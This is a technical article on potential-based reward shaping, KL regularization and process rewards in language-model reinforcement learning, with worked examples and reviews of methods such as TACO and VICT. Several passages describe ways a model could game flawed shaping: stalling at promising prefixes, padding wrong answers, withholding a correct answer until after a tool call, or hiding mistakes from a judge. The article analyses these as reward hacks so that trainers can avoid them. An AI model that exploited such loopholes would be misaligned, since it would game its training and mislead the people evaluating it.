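$$\frac{\pi^*_{\text{with}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*_{\text{without}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{Z_{\text{without}}(x)}{Z_{\text{with}}(x)}\; e^{\alpha B(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The two policies are the same exactly when this ratio is 1 for every completion that the reference can produce, which requires $B$ to be constant over those completions. Completions that the reference can't produce don't matter, because giving them any probability makes the penalty infinite, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. In practice, this rarely excludes any completions, since a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability.

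The penalty makes equal totals necessary even for a single, fully known outcome reward, whereas a trainer who knew that reward could otherwise use many bonuses with unequal totals. One-way preservation also no longer allows any additional bonuses, because there is only one optimal policy to preserve.

The outcome reward leaves all mixtures of correct answers tied, so the KL penalty determines which mixture is optimal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as the penalty weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. More generally, outputs with equal reward keep the proportions they had under the reference model, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also finds. A bonus that only breaks ties between equally rewarded outputs changes these proportions.

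The bonus multiplies the odds of one completion over another by

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\alpha\,[B(x,y_1) - B(x,y_2)]}{\beta}\Big).$$

The tilt depends on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, so a small $\alpha$ can still produce a large tilt if $\beta$ is even smaller. In the running example, completions A and C have summed PRM scores of 1.8 and 4.5. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus multiplies the odds of C over A by $e^{5.4}$, or about 221.

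To see the effect on accuracy, suppose that after the shared first step the reference writes only the four completions in the table.

| Completion | Reference | Optimum, outcome reward only | Optimum, outcome plus summed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | 79% | 98.7% | 21% |
| B (wrong, short) | 19.9% | about 0% | about 0% |
| C (correct, restated) | 1% | 1.3% | 59% |
| D (wrong, filler) | 0.1% | about 0% | 20% |

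The outcome reward nearly eliminates the wrong answers and leaves A and C in their original ratio of 79 to 1. With the summed scores, the model succeeds only 80% of the time, the same as before training. The penalty makes this failure less severe, since the best policy without it would always write D.

Capped bonuses can have little effect on the success rate even when their totals differ. If no two total bonuses differ by more than $W$, the optimal policy's log-odds of success exceed the reference's by at least $(1-\alpha W)/\beta$, compared with $1/\beta$ for the outcome reward alone. At $\alpha = 0.2$, $W = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a success rate of 50% rises to at least 99.97%, compared with 99.995% for the outcome reward alone. The choice among correct solutions can change much more. The milestone bonus gives the solution by way of 85 only 0.1 less reward than A, but this multiplies its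 odds against A by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37.

A larger $\beta$ makes the loss of accuracy more noticeable. At $\beta = 0.5$, a model that starts at 5% accuracy reaches 28% with the outcome reward alone, but a capped bonus with the same $\alpha$ and $W$ guarantees only 21%.

### The scaling trap

Suppose a trainer uses the chance of success as the potential and forgets to set it to zero at the end. A finished response has either succeeded or failed, so its potential is its outcome. The total bonus is then

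$$B(x,y) = R(x,y) - \Phi(x),$$

and the combined reward is

$$R + \alpha B = (1+\alpha)R - \alpha\Phi(x).$$

Without a penalty, this mistake is harmless. Multiplying the outcome reward by a positive number doesn't change which completions are best. With the penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{(1+\alpha)R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

which is the optimum for the outcome reward alone with $\beta$ divided by $1+\alpha$. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that rescaling a reward changes the soft-optimal policy, and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* likewise treats a larger reward scale as a smaller relative penalty.

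The change can be mistaken for a benefit of step rewards. For the model that starts at 5%, with $\beta = 0.5$, adding the bonus raises the optimal success rate from 28% to 37% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and to 74% at $\alpha = 1$. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.42 would give the same 37% without step rewards, so a fair comparison would use the smaller $\beta$ for the outcome-only run.

A weaker penalty can also favor a more concentrated policy when the model can't represent the ideal policy exactly. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct outputs close to their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Calculating the objective from Dymetman's numbers shows that the balanced policy scores higher when $\beta$ is above about 0.064, and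 the concentrated one scores higher below that. The balanced policy therefore scores higher at $\beta = 0.07$, but adding the bonus with $\alpha = 0.2$ reduces the effective $\beta$ to 0.058, where the concentrated policy scores higher. Shaping with the terminal condition would not change which policy scores higher.

Other bonuses that were harmless without a penalty also shift the regularized optimum. The bonus of 2 for answering 97 triples the outcome reward at $\alpha = 1$, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three. The final progress terms in ProCredit and TEV would make failed runs that nearly finished more likely relative to other failed runs.

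### Log-ratios as step rewards

Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy in the soft Bellman equations and substituting for $Q_\beta$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q_\beta(s,a) - V_\beta(s) = u(s,a) + V_\beta(s') - V_\beta(s).$$

The log-ratio of the regularized optimum to the reference is therefore the original reward plus a difference in soft values. This is ordinary potential-based shaping with $V_\beta$ as the potential, and it meets the terminal condition. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) states a version of this result in which the change in process reward from one step to the next equals a token's log-ratio.

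In the running example, the end-of-text token is again a separate move and receives the outcome reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$ are as follows:

| Completion | Step 1 | Step 2 | Later steps | End of text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | +0.047 | +0.022 | none | 0 | 0.069 |
| B (wrong, short) | +0.047 | −0.978 | none | 0 | −0.931 |
| C (correct, restated) | +0.047 | +0.022 | 0, three times | 0 | 0.069 |
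| D (wrong, filler) | +0.047 | −0.978 | 0, ten times | 0 | −0.931 |

These step rewards have the same advantages as shaping by the chance of success. In each case, they add up to the outcome reward minus 0.931, the prompt's soft value.

A trainer can safely use the $\beta$-scaled log-ratios instead of the outcome reward, since they already contain it. Adding them to the outcome reward counts the outcome twice, which is an instance of the scaling trap. Weighting them by $w$ and the outcome reward by $1-w$, as in RED, avoids this. Without the factor $\beta$, the log-ratios sum to $(R - V_\beta(x))/\beta$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the outcome reward by 10.

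Zhang (2026) proves in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that a policy's log-ratios equal the soft advantages $Q_\beta - V_\beta$ at an exact fit, but notes that this describes the fitted policy, not what training a neural network produces. Nobody has the exact optimum before training, and a policy partway through training need not have this property.

### What another model's log-ratio rewards

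One might hope to detect a bad log-ratio by checking whether its values are consistent from one token to the next. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can't work. For any model $q$, define a running value that starts at some number for the prompt and adds $\beta\log(q/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at each token. At every prefix,

$$\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{q(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = \beta\log\sum_a q(a\mid s) = 0,$$

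so the running value always satisfies the soft Bellman equation between tokens. An error can show only at the end, where the running value should equal the outcome reward. Cohen and colleagues turned this into a training method that fits only the final value. On competitive programming problems, it beat PPO at finding at least one correct solution in ten attempts.

Every model is thus the regularized optimum for some reward, but that reward may have little to do with correct answers. The closed form shows what happens if a trainer adds $\alpha\beta\log(q/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the outcome reward anyway. The optimal policy is then proportional to

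$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\;q(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The log-ratio reward replaces the reference with a blend of the reference and $q$, or with $q$ alone at $\alpha = 1$. This may be useful if $q$ is a better starting point, but it changes the optimum whenever $q$ differs from the reference, because only a constant bonus would leave the optimum unchanged and the log-ratio of two different probability distributions is never constant.

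*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) takes its log-ratio from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses. The paper first argues that the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities are a shaped version of the task reward and so have the same optimal policies. But this "task reward" is whatever reward makes the fine-tuned model optimal, and it may not measure correctness. Raw log-probabilities also favour short answers, because each token adds zero or a negative number.

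To remove this bias, Li and colleagues subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning. In one test, they took a correct solution to a problem about overtime pay and changed the multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. The altered digit received a low reward, while most other tokens' rewards barely changed. Training on these rewards improved the fine-tuned models on instruction-following benchmarks.

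However, the closed form shows that with a penalty of weight 1 for moving away from the halfway checkpoint, the optimum for this reward is the fine-tuned model. Any improvement over that model must come from a different setting, such as a weaker penalty, which pushes the model further in the direction that fine-tuning had already taken. Li and colleagues prove that a large enough gain in the log-ratio reward implies a gain in the true reward, but their bound subtracts $2H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the maximum length and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on any token. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the subtracted term is 10.

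Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, tested log-ratios that come from giving a model a hint. A judge wrote one helpful and one misleading explanation for each solution, and each token's score was the log-ratio between its probabilities under the two hints. There is a good argument for such scores. If the two distributions really described the next token in successful and in failed solutions, Bayes' rule would make the log-ratio equal to

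$$\log\frac{p(s')}{1-p(s')} - \log\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success. This is a potential difference, with the log-odds of success as the potential. The first step of the running example would earn 1.39. Even this ideal score lacks the terminal condition, since the log-odds are infinite once the outcome is certain, and a hint doesn't have to produce the two distributions that the argument requires.

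On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the hint scores separated correct solutions from incorrect ones no better than chance. A random correct solution outscored a random incorrect one 50.5% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues then trained gpt-oss-20b with five ways of adding the scores to each token's advantage. Accuracy was between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for the outcome reward alone. The two versions with a KL correction stayed closer to the reference model but were no more accurate, at 24.2% and 25.0%. A separate judge that saw the same material picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the hints did contain useful information that the log-ratio failed to extract.

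The same kind of score worked on biology questions when the hint was the correct answer. Correct responses outscored incorrect ones 81% to 92% of the time, and training Qwen3-8B to match its own hinted predictions raised accuracy from 31.5% to 58.3% without step-by-step thinking and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it. The model, task and training method all differ from those in the mathematics experiment, so we can't tell which of them explains the different outcome. Nguyen and colleagues recommend measuring, before training on a log-ratio, whether its average over a response separates right answers from wrong ones. These results support that check, which takes little compute.

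## Which training choices break the guarantee?

A KL or entropy term leaves the guarantee intact as long as the step rewards cancel. The cancellation often fails because training code doesn't add up the rewards as the proof does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists replay buffers, learned value estimates and reward normalization among the parts of a modern training system that the guarantee must hold with. Below, finished responses have potential 0 and $\alpha = 1$ unless stated otherwise.

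### Mismatched discounts

Suppose a trainer computes step rewards as $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ with $\gamma < 1$, but adds them up without a discount, as is usual for text. Over $N$ moves, the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

The last term should not be there. If potentials are positive, it penalizes the model for every move, and more heavily at promising prefixes. The table shows the running example with the chance of success as the potential and $\gamma = 0.95$.

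| Completion | Potentials along the way | Extra term | Bonus plus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | 0.8, 1 | −0.09 | 0.41 |
| B (wrong, short) | 0.8, 0 | −0.04 | −0.54 |
| C (correct, restated) | 0.8, then 1 four times | −0.24 | 0.26 |
| D (wrong, filler) | 0.8, then 0 eleven times | −0.04 | −0.54 |

Each restatement in C now incurs a penalty of 0.05, which a trainer who wants short answers might welcome. But the filler in D isn't penalized, because its potential is zero. The penalty can also outweigh the outcome reward. With one step reward per token, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 0.9 throughout, a correct solution of 120 tokens loses about 1.07, so an immediate wrong guess would score higher. Negative potentials, such as minus the distance to a goal, turn the penalty into a reward for length.

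The opposite mistake is to use plain differences $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ when the return is discounted:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

With positive potentials, the extra term rewards the model for lingering at promising prefixes. The model gains the potential early and loses it at the end, and discounting shrinks that loss the longer the model waits.

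Suppose a prefix has potential 0.9, but the model would answer correctly only half the time. Answering now gives an expected return of $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$. If the model first writes 100 filler steps that leave the potential unchanged, the same −0.4 arrives 100 steps later and counts as only −0.15 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The model would therefore learn to stall wherever the PRM's potential exceeds the chance of success. With matching discounts, waiting would return −0.72, so the model would do better to answer immediately.

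Using the same $\gamma$ in the step rewards and in the return fixes both cases. For text, that normally means $\gamma = 1$. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective without changing the optimum, but this also requires matching discounts. Under the first mismatch, adding $c$ to every unfinished prefix's potential would subtract $(1-\gamma)c$ from the return for every extra move.

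A learned value estimate, or critic, can bring the lingering term back even when $\gamma = 1$. PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which Shen and colleagues write as a sum of one-step errors

$$\delta_t = u_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step. If the critic has learned the shaped value $V - \Phi$, the potentials cancel inside each $\delta_t$. If it still estimates the old value $V$, the sum contains $\lambda^l[\Phi(s_{t+l+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+l})]$ for each later step $l$, which is the formula for plain differences with $\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$. Hounwanou and colleagues accordingly require the value estimator to see the shaped reward consistently, and their code adds the shaping reward before the training library reads any rewards.

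### Responses that hit the token limit

When a response reaches the token limit in mid-solution, the code may compute its last step reward from the PRM score as usual. The response then keeps its potential. Consider a prefix with potential $\Phi$ from which the model would answer correctly with probability $q$. Answering is worth $q - \alpha\Phi$ from that point, while filling the remaining space with text that holds the potential steady is worth 0. Stalling therefore pays when

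$$\alpha\Phi > q.$$

After the shared first step of the running example, the potential is 0.8. At $\alpha = 1$, a model whose chance of success $q$ from there is 60% gets 0.2 less reward by answering than by stalling. At $\alpha = 0.2$, stalling is better only if $q$ is below 16%, so the problem is mostly confined to hard prompts. Answering would still be best for a model that could always answer correctly, but models in training can't. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off makes stalling worth $-\alpha\Phi$, which is $q$ less than answering is worth.

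Some cut-offs don't end the response, however. A trainer may process only the first part of a long run and let the critic estimate the rest. Shen and colleagues explain that the value after the last move is zero at a true end but comes from the critic when the run is truncated. The potential has to stay when the run is truncated. A critic trained on shaped rewards estimates $V - \Phi$, and adding the retained $\Phi$ gives the correct value, $V$. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract it twice.

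Even when the potential is correctly set to zero at the end of an episode, a large potential just before the end can lead a learner with poor value estimates to undervalue finishing, because the reward for the last move is the outcome reward minus that potential. Müller and Kudenko's robot system gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and keeps potentials below 0.9, so the total reward for the move into the goal is always positive.

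### Potentials that change and judges that disagree with themselves

A trainer may want to update the PRM as the policy improves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to this case, which earlier proofs had excluded by assuming that a state's potential never changes. As *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) states their formula, the step reward is

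$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent arrives in $s$ and $s'$. The sum over an episode is

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N,t_N) - \Phi(s_0,t_0).$$

If the code instead recomputes a prefix's potential with a newer PRM before subtracting it, the intermediate terms no longer cancel. For text, the simplest solution is to score the whole response with one version of the PRM. Müller and Kudenko's robot system reuses old experience, so after each update it recomputes all the stored shaping rewards with the new potential.

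A language model used as a judge causes the same problem without any update, because it may give the same prefix two different scores. Each intermediate prefix appears in two step rewards, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next. If the code calls the judge separately each time, with errors $\varepsilon_k$ and $\varepsilon'_k$, the total contains

$$\sum_k (\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon'_k).$$

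Suppose the judge rates each intermediate prefix twice, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 50 prefixes, the sum of these errors has a standard deviation of 1, equal to the reward for a correct answer. Such errors slow learning but average out over many responses, while a consistent bias does not. If the judge rates a prefix 0.02 higher as the end of a step than as the start of the next, the model gets an extra 0.02 per step, and 50 needless steps add as much reward as a correct answer.

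Scoring each prefix once and storing the score fixes both problems, even if the stored score is wrong.

### Missing and clipped scores

Hounwanou and colleagues ask their judge for a number between 0 and 1 and clamp anything outside that range. They warn that once more than about 1% of replies are malformed or out of range, the shaping is "no longer strictly potential-based". Exceeding 1% is a useful warning sign, but whether the guarantee fails depends on how the code handles those replies.

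Clamping a score and using a fixed default for unreadable replies both preserve the guarantee, because the prefix still has a single score that the code uses in both step rewards involving it. Setting the step reward to zero when a score is missing breaks the guarantee. In completion D, the faulty subtraction lowers the potential from 0.8 to 0. If the judge returns no usable score there, the code skips both step rewards that involve that prefix, and the total bonus becomes +0.3 instead of −0.5. The model could then gain by writing its mistakes in a form that the judge can't score. Carrying the last valid score forward avoids this, because the step reward at the next readable score includes the whole change since the last valid one.

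Clipping the differences also breaks the cancellation. Suppose the code limits each step reward to between −0.5 and 0.5. A mistake that lowers the potential by 0.8 then lowers the total reward by only 0.5, while two steps that each recover 0.4 add the full 0.8. The model gains 0.3 every time it makes a mistake and corrects it this way. Clipping the scores before subtracting them doesn't break the cancellation.

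### Standardizing rewards within a group

Some trainers standardize step rewards before summing them, as in the run by Rahman and colleagues where the model merged its steps. If the group's step rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, shaping rewards that used to cancel down to $-\Phi(x)$ now add up, over $K$ steps, to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{F_k - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-\Phi(x) - K\mu}{\sigma}.$$

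The mean was positive in that run. If the potential at the prompt is positive, the shaping rewards sum to a negative number, so their mean is negative and training rewards padding instead.

We can see how much by treating the four completions of the running example as one group and counting the end-of-text token as a step. The mean is −0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.377. The outcome advantage below is the outcome reward after the same kind of standardization.

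| Completion | Steps | Bonus before | Bonus after | Outcome advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | 3 | −0.5 | −0.69 | +1 | 0.31 |
| B (wrong, short) | 3 | −0.5 | −0.69 | −1 | −1.69 |
| C (correct, restated) | 6 | −0.5 | −0.05 | +1 | 0.95 |
| D (wrong, filler) | 13 | −0.5 | 1.43 | −1 | 0.43 |

The four bonuses were equal before standardization, but afterwards the padded wrong answer scores higher than the short correct one. Standardizing each step position separately distorts the rewards further, because a rise at step 2 and the matching fall at step 5 are divided by different numbers and no longer cancel.

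A trainer can restore the guarantee by standardizing the potentials first, setting them to zero at finished responses, and then taking differences. The step rewards then add up to the same total for every response in the group again. Dividing all the step rewards by one number without subtracting a mean also preserves the cancellation.

GRPO divides the outcome reward by the group's standard deviation too, and this changes how much each prompt counts. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the update follows

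$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

A prompt with $p = 0.5$ has a weight of 2, and one with $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$ has a weight of about 10. The best policy for any single prompt is still the one with the highest $p$, but a network with limited capacity may improve on one prompt by getting worse on another. Suppose it can solve two prompts either 50% and 90% of the time, or 40% and 98%. The first option has the higher average accuracy, 70% against 69%. The sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is 4.07 for the first and 4.23 for the second, so GRPO favours the second. This happens with or without step rewards. Han and Hu describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that restores the original weights by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation.

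Han and Hu also point out that adding the same constant to every reward can change the update when the trainer caps sample weights. In large systems, the model that writes the responses often differs slightly from the model that the trainer updates. Trainers correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, and they usually cap that ratio to keep a few samples from dominating.

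Take a prefix with two possible next tokens. The updated model gives each a probability of 50%, but the model that wrote the responses gave them 20% and 80%, so the ratios are 2.5 and 0.625. Adding $c$ to the reward of both tokens changes the gradient for the first token's score (its logit) by

$$c\,(0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.5) = 0.$$

If the trainer caps the ratio at 1.5, the change is $-0.1c$. Potential-based shaping adds $-\Phi(s)$ to the value of every next token, so $c = -\Phi(s)$. When $\Phi(s) = 0.8$, shaping pushes the model towards the first token by 0.08, regardless of where that token leads.

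Subtracting the group's mean reward removes a shift that is the same for all responses, but it doesn't remove $-\Phi(s)$, which varies between prefixes. Score centering, which Han and Hu recommend for token-level ratios, does remove $-\Phi(s)$. It subtracts the average over the vocabulary at each prefix from each token's weighted gradient, so any term shared by all possible next tokens cancels.

### TACO and its missing terms

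Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, offer a rare case of a paper that proves invariance and then explains why its own training method doesn't inherit it. They train models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop, zoom or compute. Just before a tool call, the trainer makes the model give an answer, $a_1$. After the call and the reasoning that follows it, the trainer asks again and gets $a_2$. An answer checker $r$ scores each as 1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing, and the tool call earns

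$$\Delta = r(a_2) - r(a_1).$$

Feng and colleagues treat the checker's score as a potential and repeat the telescoping proof, assuming the potential is zero at the end. They note that in training they standardize $\Delta$ over a group of eight responses and apply it to the whole response. They also note that a forced answer only approximates a state's value. They therefore call the proof "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

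Standardization isn't the only obstacle. A full set of shaping rewards would have three terms: $r(a_1) - \Phi(x)$ for the reasoning before the call, $\Delta$ for the call, and $-r(a_2)$ at the end. TACO uses only the middle one. The answer after the call is normally also the final answer, so before standardization, with their weight of 0.15, the total is

$$r(a_2) + 0.15\,\Delta = 1.15\,r(a_2) - 0.15\,r(a_1).$$

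A response that is correct both before and after the tool call earns 1, while one that is wrong before and correct after earns 1.3. A model therefore earns more by getting the first answer wrong and using the tool to correct it. Feng and colleagues show that a model can't raise $\Delta$ by writing its final answer early, since that raises both scores. But it can raise $\Delta$ by withholding a correct answer until after the call. Tracking first-answer accuracy during training would show whether this happens.

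The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best rival agent of similar size. On five of the benchmarks, the full method scored 72.0%, and rewarding the sum $r(a_1) + r(a_2)$ instead of the difference lowered this to 67.5%. With the sum, the accuracy reward rose fastest early in training, then levelled off below that of ordinary GRPO, because the model was rewarded twice for writing the answer early. This is good evidence for using differences instead of raw scores, even when the differences don't fully cancel. None of the runs used the complete potential form, so the results don't test it.

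### VICT and a deliberate change to the update

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, make no claim of invariance. Their method leaves the outcome reward alone and changes the advantages that GRPO computes from it. It applies to tasks where a program judges success by checking several facts, such as whether an online purchase is the right product, in the right size and under budget. For each run, VICT looks for a small set of checks that would have changed the score, then credits or blames the actions that the log links to those checks. The advantage of action $t$ in run $i$ becomes

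$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\text{clip}\big(A_{i,t}^{\text{VICT}}, -c, c\big),$$

where $A_i^{\text{base}}$ is the usual advantage of the whole run. In a household task that requires heating an egg and putting it on the countertop, a failed run can still earn credit for picking up the egg, while the wrong final placement takes extra blame.

This correction depends on the action, so the expected update no longer follows the gradient of the success rate. The update would still follow that gradient if the correction depended only on the state. Li and colleagues say that the correction can introduce bias through its weight, the clipping, the search for relevant checks, and gaps in the log.

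The harm is limited because VICT makes no correction when a run's base advantage is zero, as it is for every run in a group where all the runs succeed. Training therefore doesn't change a policy that always succeeds, except through the KL penalty. If a policy still fails sometimes, the bias could lead it to a lower success rate than ordinary training would reach.

In the experiments, it did the opposite. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

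| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| A direct reward for each check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT with randomly reassigned actions | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

Adapting the method to a new domain took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and training on these two benchmarks took 12% to 17% longer. Most of the gain disappears when the same amount of credit goes to the wrong actions, so most of it comes from crediting the action that satisfied each check.

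## What can a step reward add if the optimum stays the same?

VICT raised success rates by changing which actions received credit. Potential-based shaping can't change that credit on average if it meets the terminal condition and the trainer credits each step with all the reward that follows it. A possible objection to exact preservation, then, is that a reward that never changes the best policy may not change anything else either.

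### Shaping as a baseline

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO follow an estimate of

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward. Without a discount, the shaping rewards from step $t$ onward telescope to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so each step receives a credit of $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. The subtracted term depends on the prefix but not on the action. Its average effect at a prefix $s$ is

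$$-\Phi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = -\Phi(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A term with this property is called a baseline. The expected update is therefore the same with an excellent PRM, a random one or none at all, and only its variance can change.

A step reward can increase or decrease the variance of the policy's updates. Suppose a policy chooses between a correct last step, worth 1, and a faulty one, worth 0. The table shows the update to the correct step's logit.

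| Chance of the correct step | Potential of the prefix | Update after the correct step | Update after the faulty step | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

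The first three rows match the running example after the shared first step. In that example, using the chance of success as the potential makes the variance nine times as large, but on the harder choice it nearly halves the variance. In both cases, a different potential would remove the variance completely.

Han and Hu's general rule is that the best baseline for whole responses is the average reward, weighted by the squared size of each response's gradient. The plain mean is best only if reward and squared gradient size are uncorrelated. That is unlikely for language models, because longer responses have larger gradients and length often correlates with reward. A potential could therefore improve on the mean, but nobody trains a PRM for that purpose.

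Shaping adds even less when the trainer already subtracts a baseline, as most do. For example, once a PPO critic has learned the shaped rewards, the potentials cancel in the advantages, so even the variance is the same as without shaping.

GRPO gives each whole response one score, and the bonus cancels exactly. Every response to a prompt has the same total bonus, $-\Phi(x)$, so subtracting the group mean removes it, and the standard deviation doesn't change. In the running example, the outcome rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the shaped totals are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Standardizing either list gives +1, −1, +1 and −1, so running the PRM takes extra compute without changing the update.

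*Length Value Model* (2026) considers using a model of response length as the potential and notes that even this shaping doesn't directly reward short outputs.

### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, shows that a learner can get the same effect without any shaping rewards. The proof concerns Q-learning, which stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After every move, the learner shifts the estimate by a fraction of the error

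$$\delta = u + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Take one learner that receives shaping rewards and starts from estimates $Q_0(s,a)$, and another that receives none and starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be how far an estimate has moved since the start. For both learners, the error is

$$u + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a') + \Delta(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta(s,a).$$

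The first learner gets the potentials from the shaping reward, and the second gets them from its starting estimates. Given the same experience, both therefore make the same updates at every step. Their estimates differ only by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, so the learners also behave identically if their choices depend only on differences between estimates. The same algebra applies to a PPO critic. Adding a fixed $\Phi$ to its output has the same effect on the one-step errors as adding the shaping rewards.

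Good initial estimates can help a lot early in learning. Suppose a learner uses the chance of success as its initial estimates and tries the faulty subtraction. Its estimate for that step starts to fall at once from 0.8 towards 0. If the estimates had all started at zero, the attempt would have produced no prediction error, and the learner would have learned nothing from it.

But a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the learner must find a goal. If the starting estimates are too low, finding it may take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial. For text, even polynomial time can still be impractical, because the number of prefixes is exponential in the length.

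### Shorter horizons

Shaping can change the expected update when the trainer doesn't use the full return. Suppose each step gets credit only for the next $n$ steps. The shaping rewards in this window add up to

$$\Phi(s_{t+n}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

and the first term can depend on the action. In completion D, ten filler steps separate the faulty subtraction from the end. With $n = 3$, the outcome reward gives that subtraction no credit or blame, while shaping gives it −0.8. If $\Phi$ is the policy's true value, the truncated credit points in the right direction on average and avoids the noise of everything after the window. If $\Phi$ is wrong, its errors enter the update. Bootstrapping, in which a critic's estimate stands in for the rest of the return, has the same strength and weakness.

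Robot training usually combines a discount with a critic, so shaping can help more there. Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run (*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, 2023). The baseline mainly rewarded moving and turning at the commanded speeds. They added rewards for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and a regular leg posture. One version gave these rewards directly at every moment, and another rewarded only changes in them. They ran each version ten times.

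The potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the others, but its results were more consistent. The variance of the final baseline reward across runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for no shaping. The potential-based version was also much less sensitive to the weight of each added reward, which Jeon and colleagues varied from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. At high weights, direct shaping made the robot satisfy the added rewards at the expense of running. At the tuned weights, the directly shaped robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the potential-based one ran at 0.639 metres.

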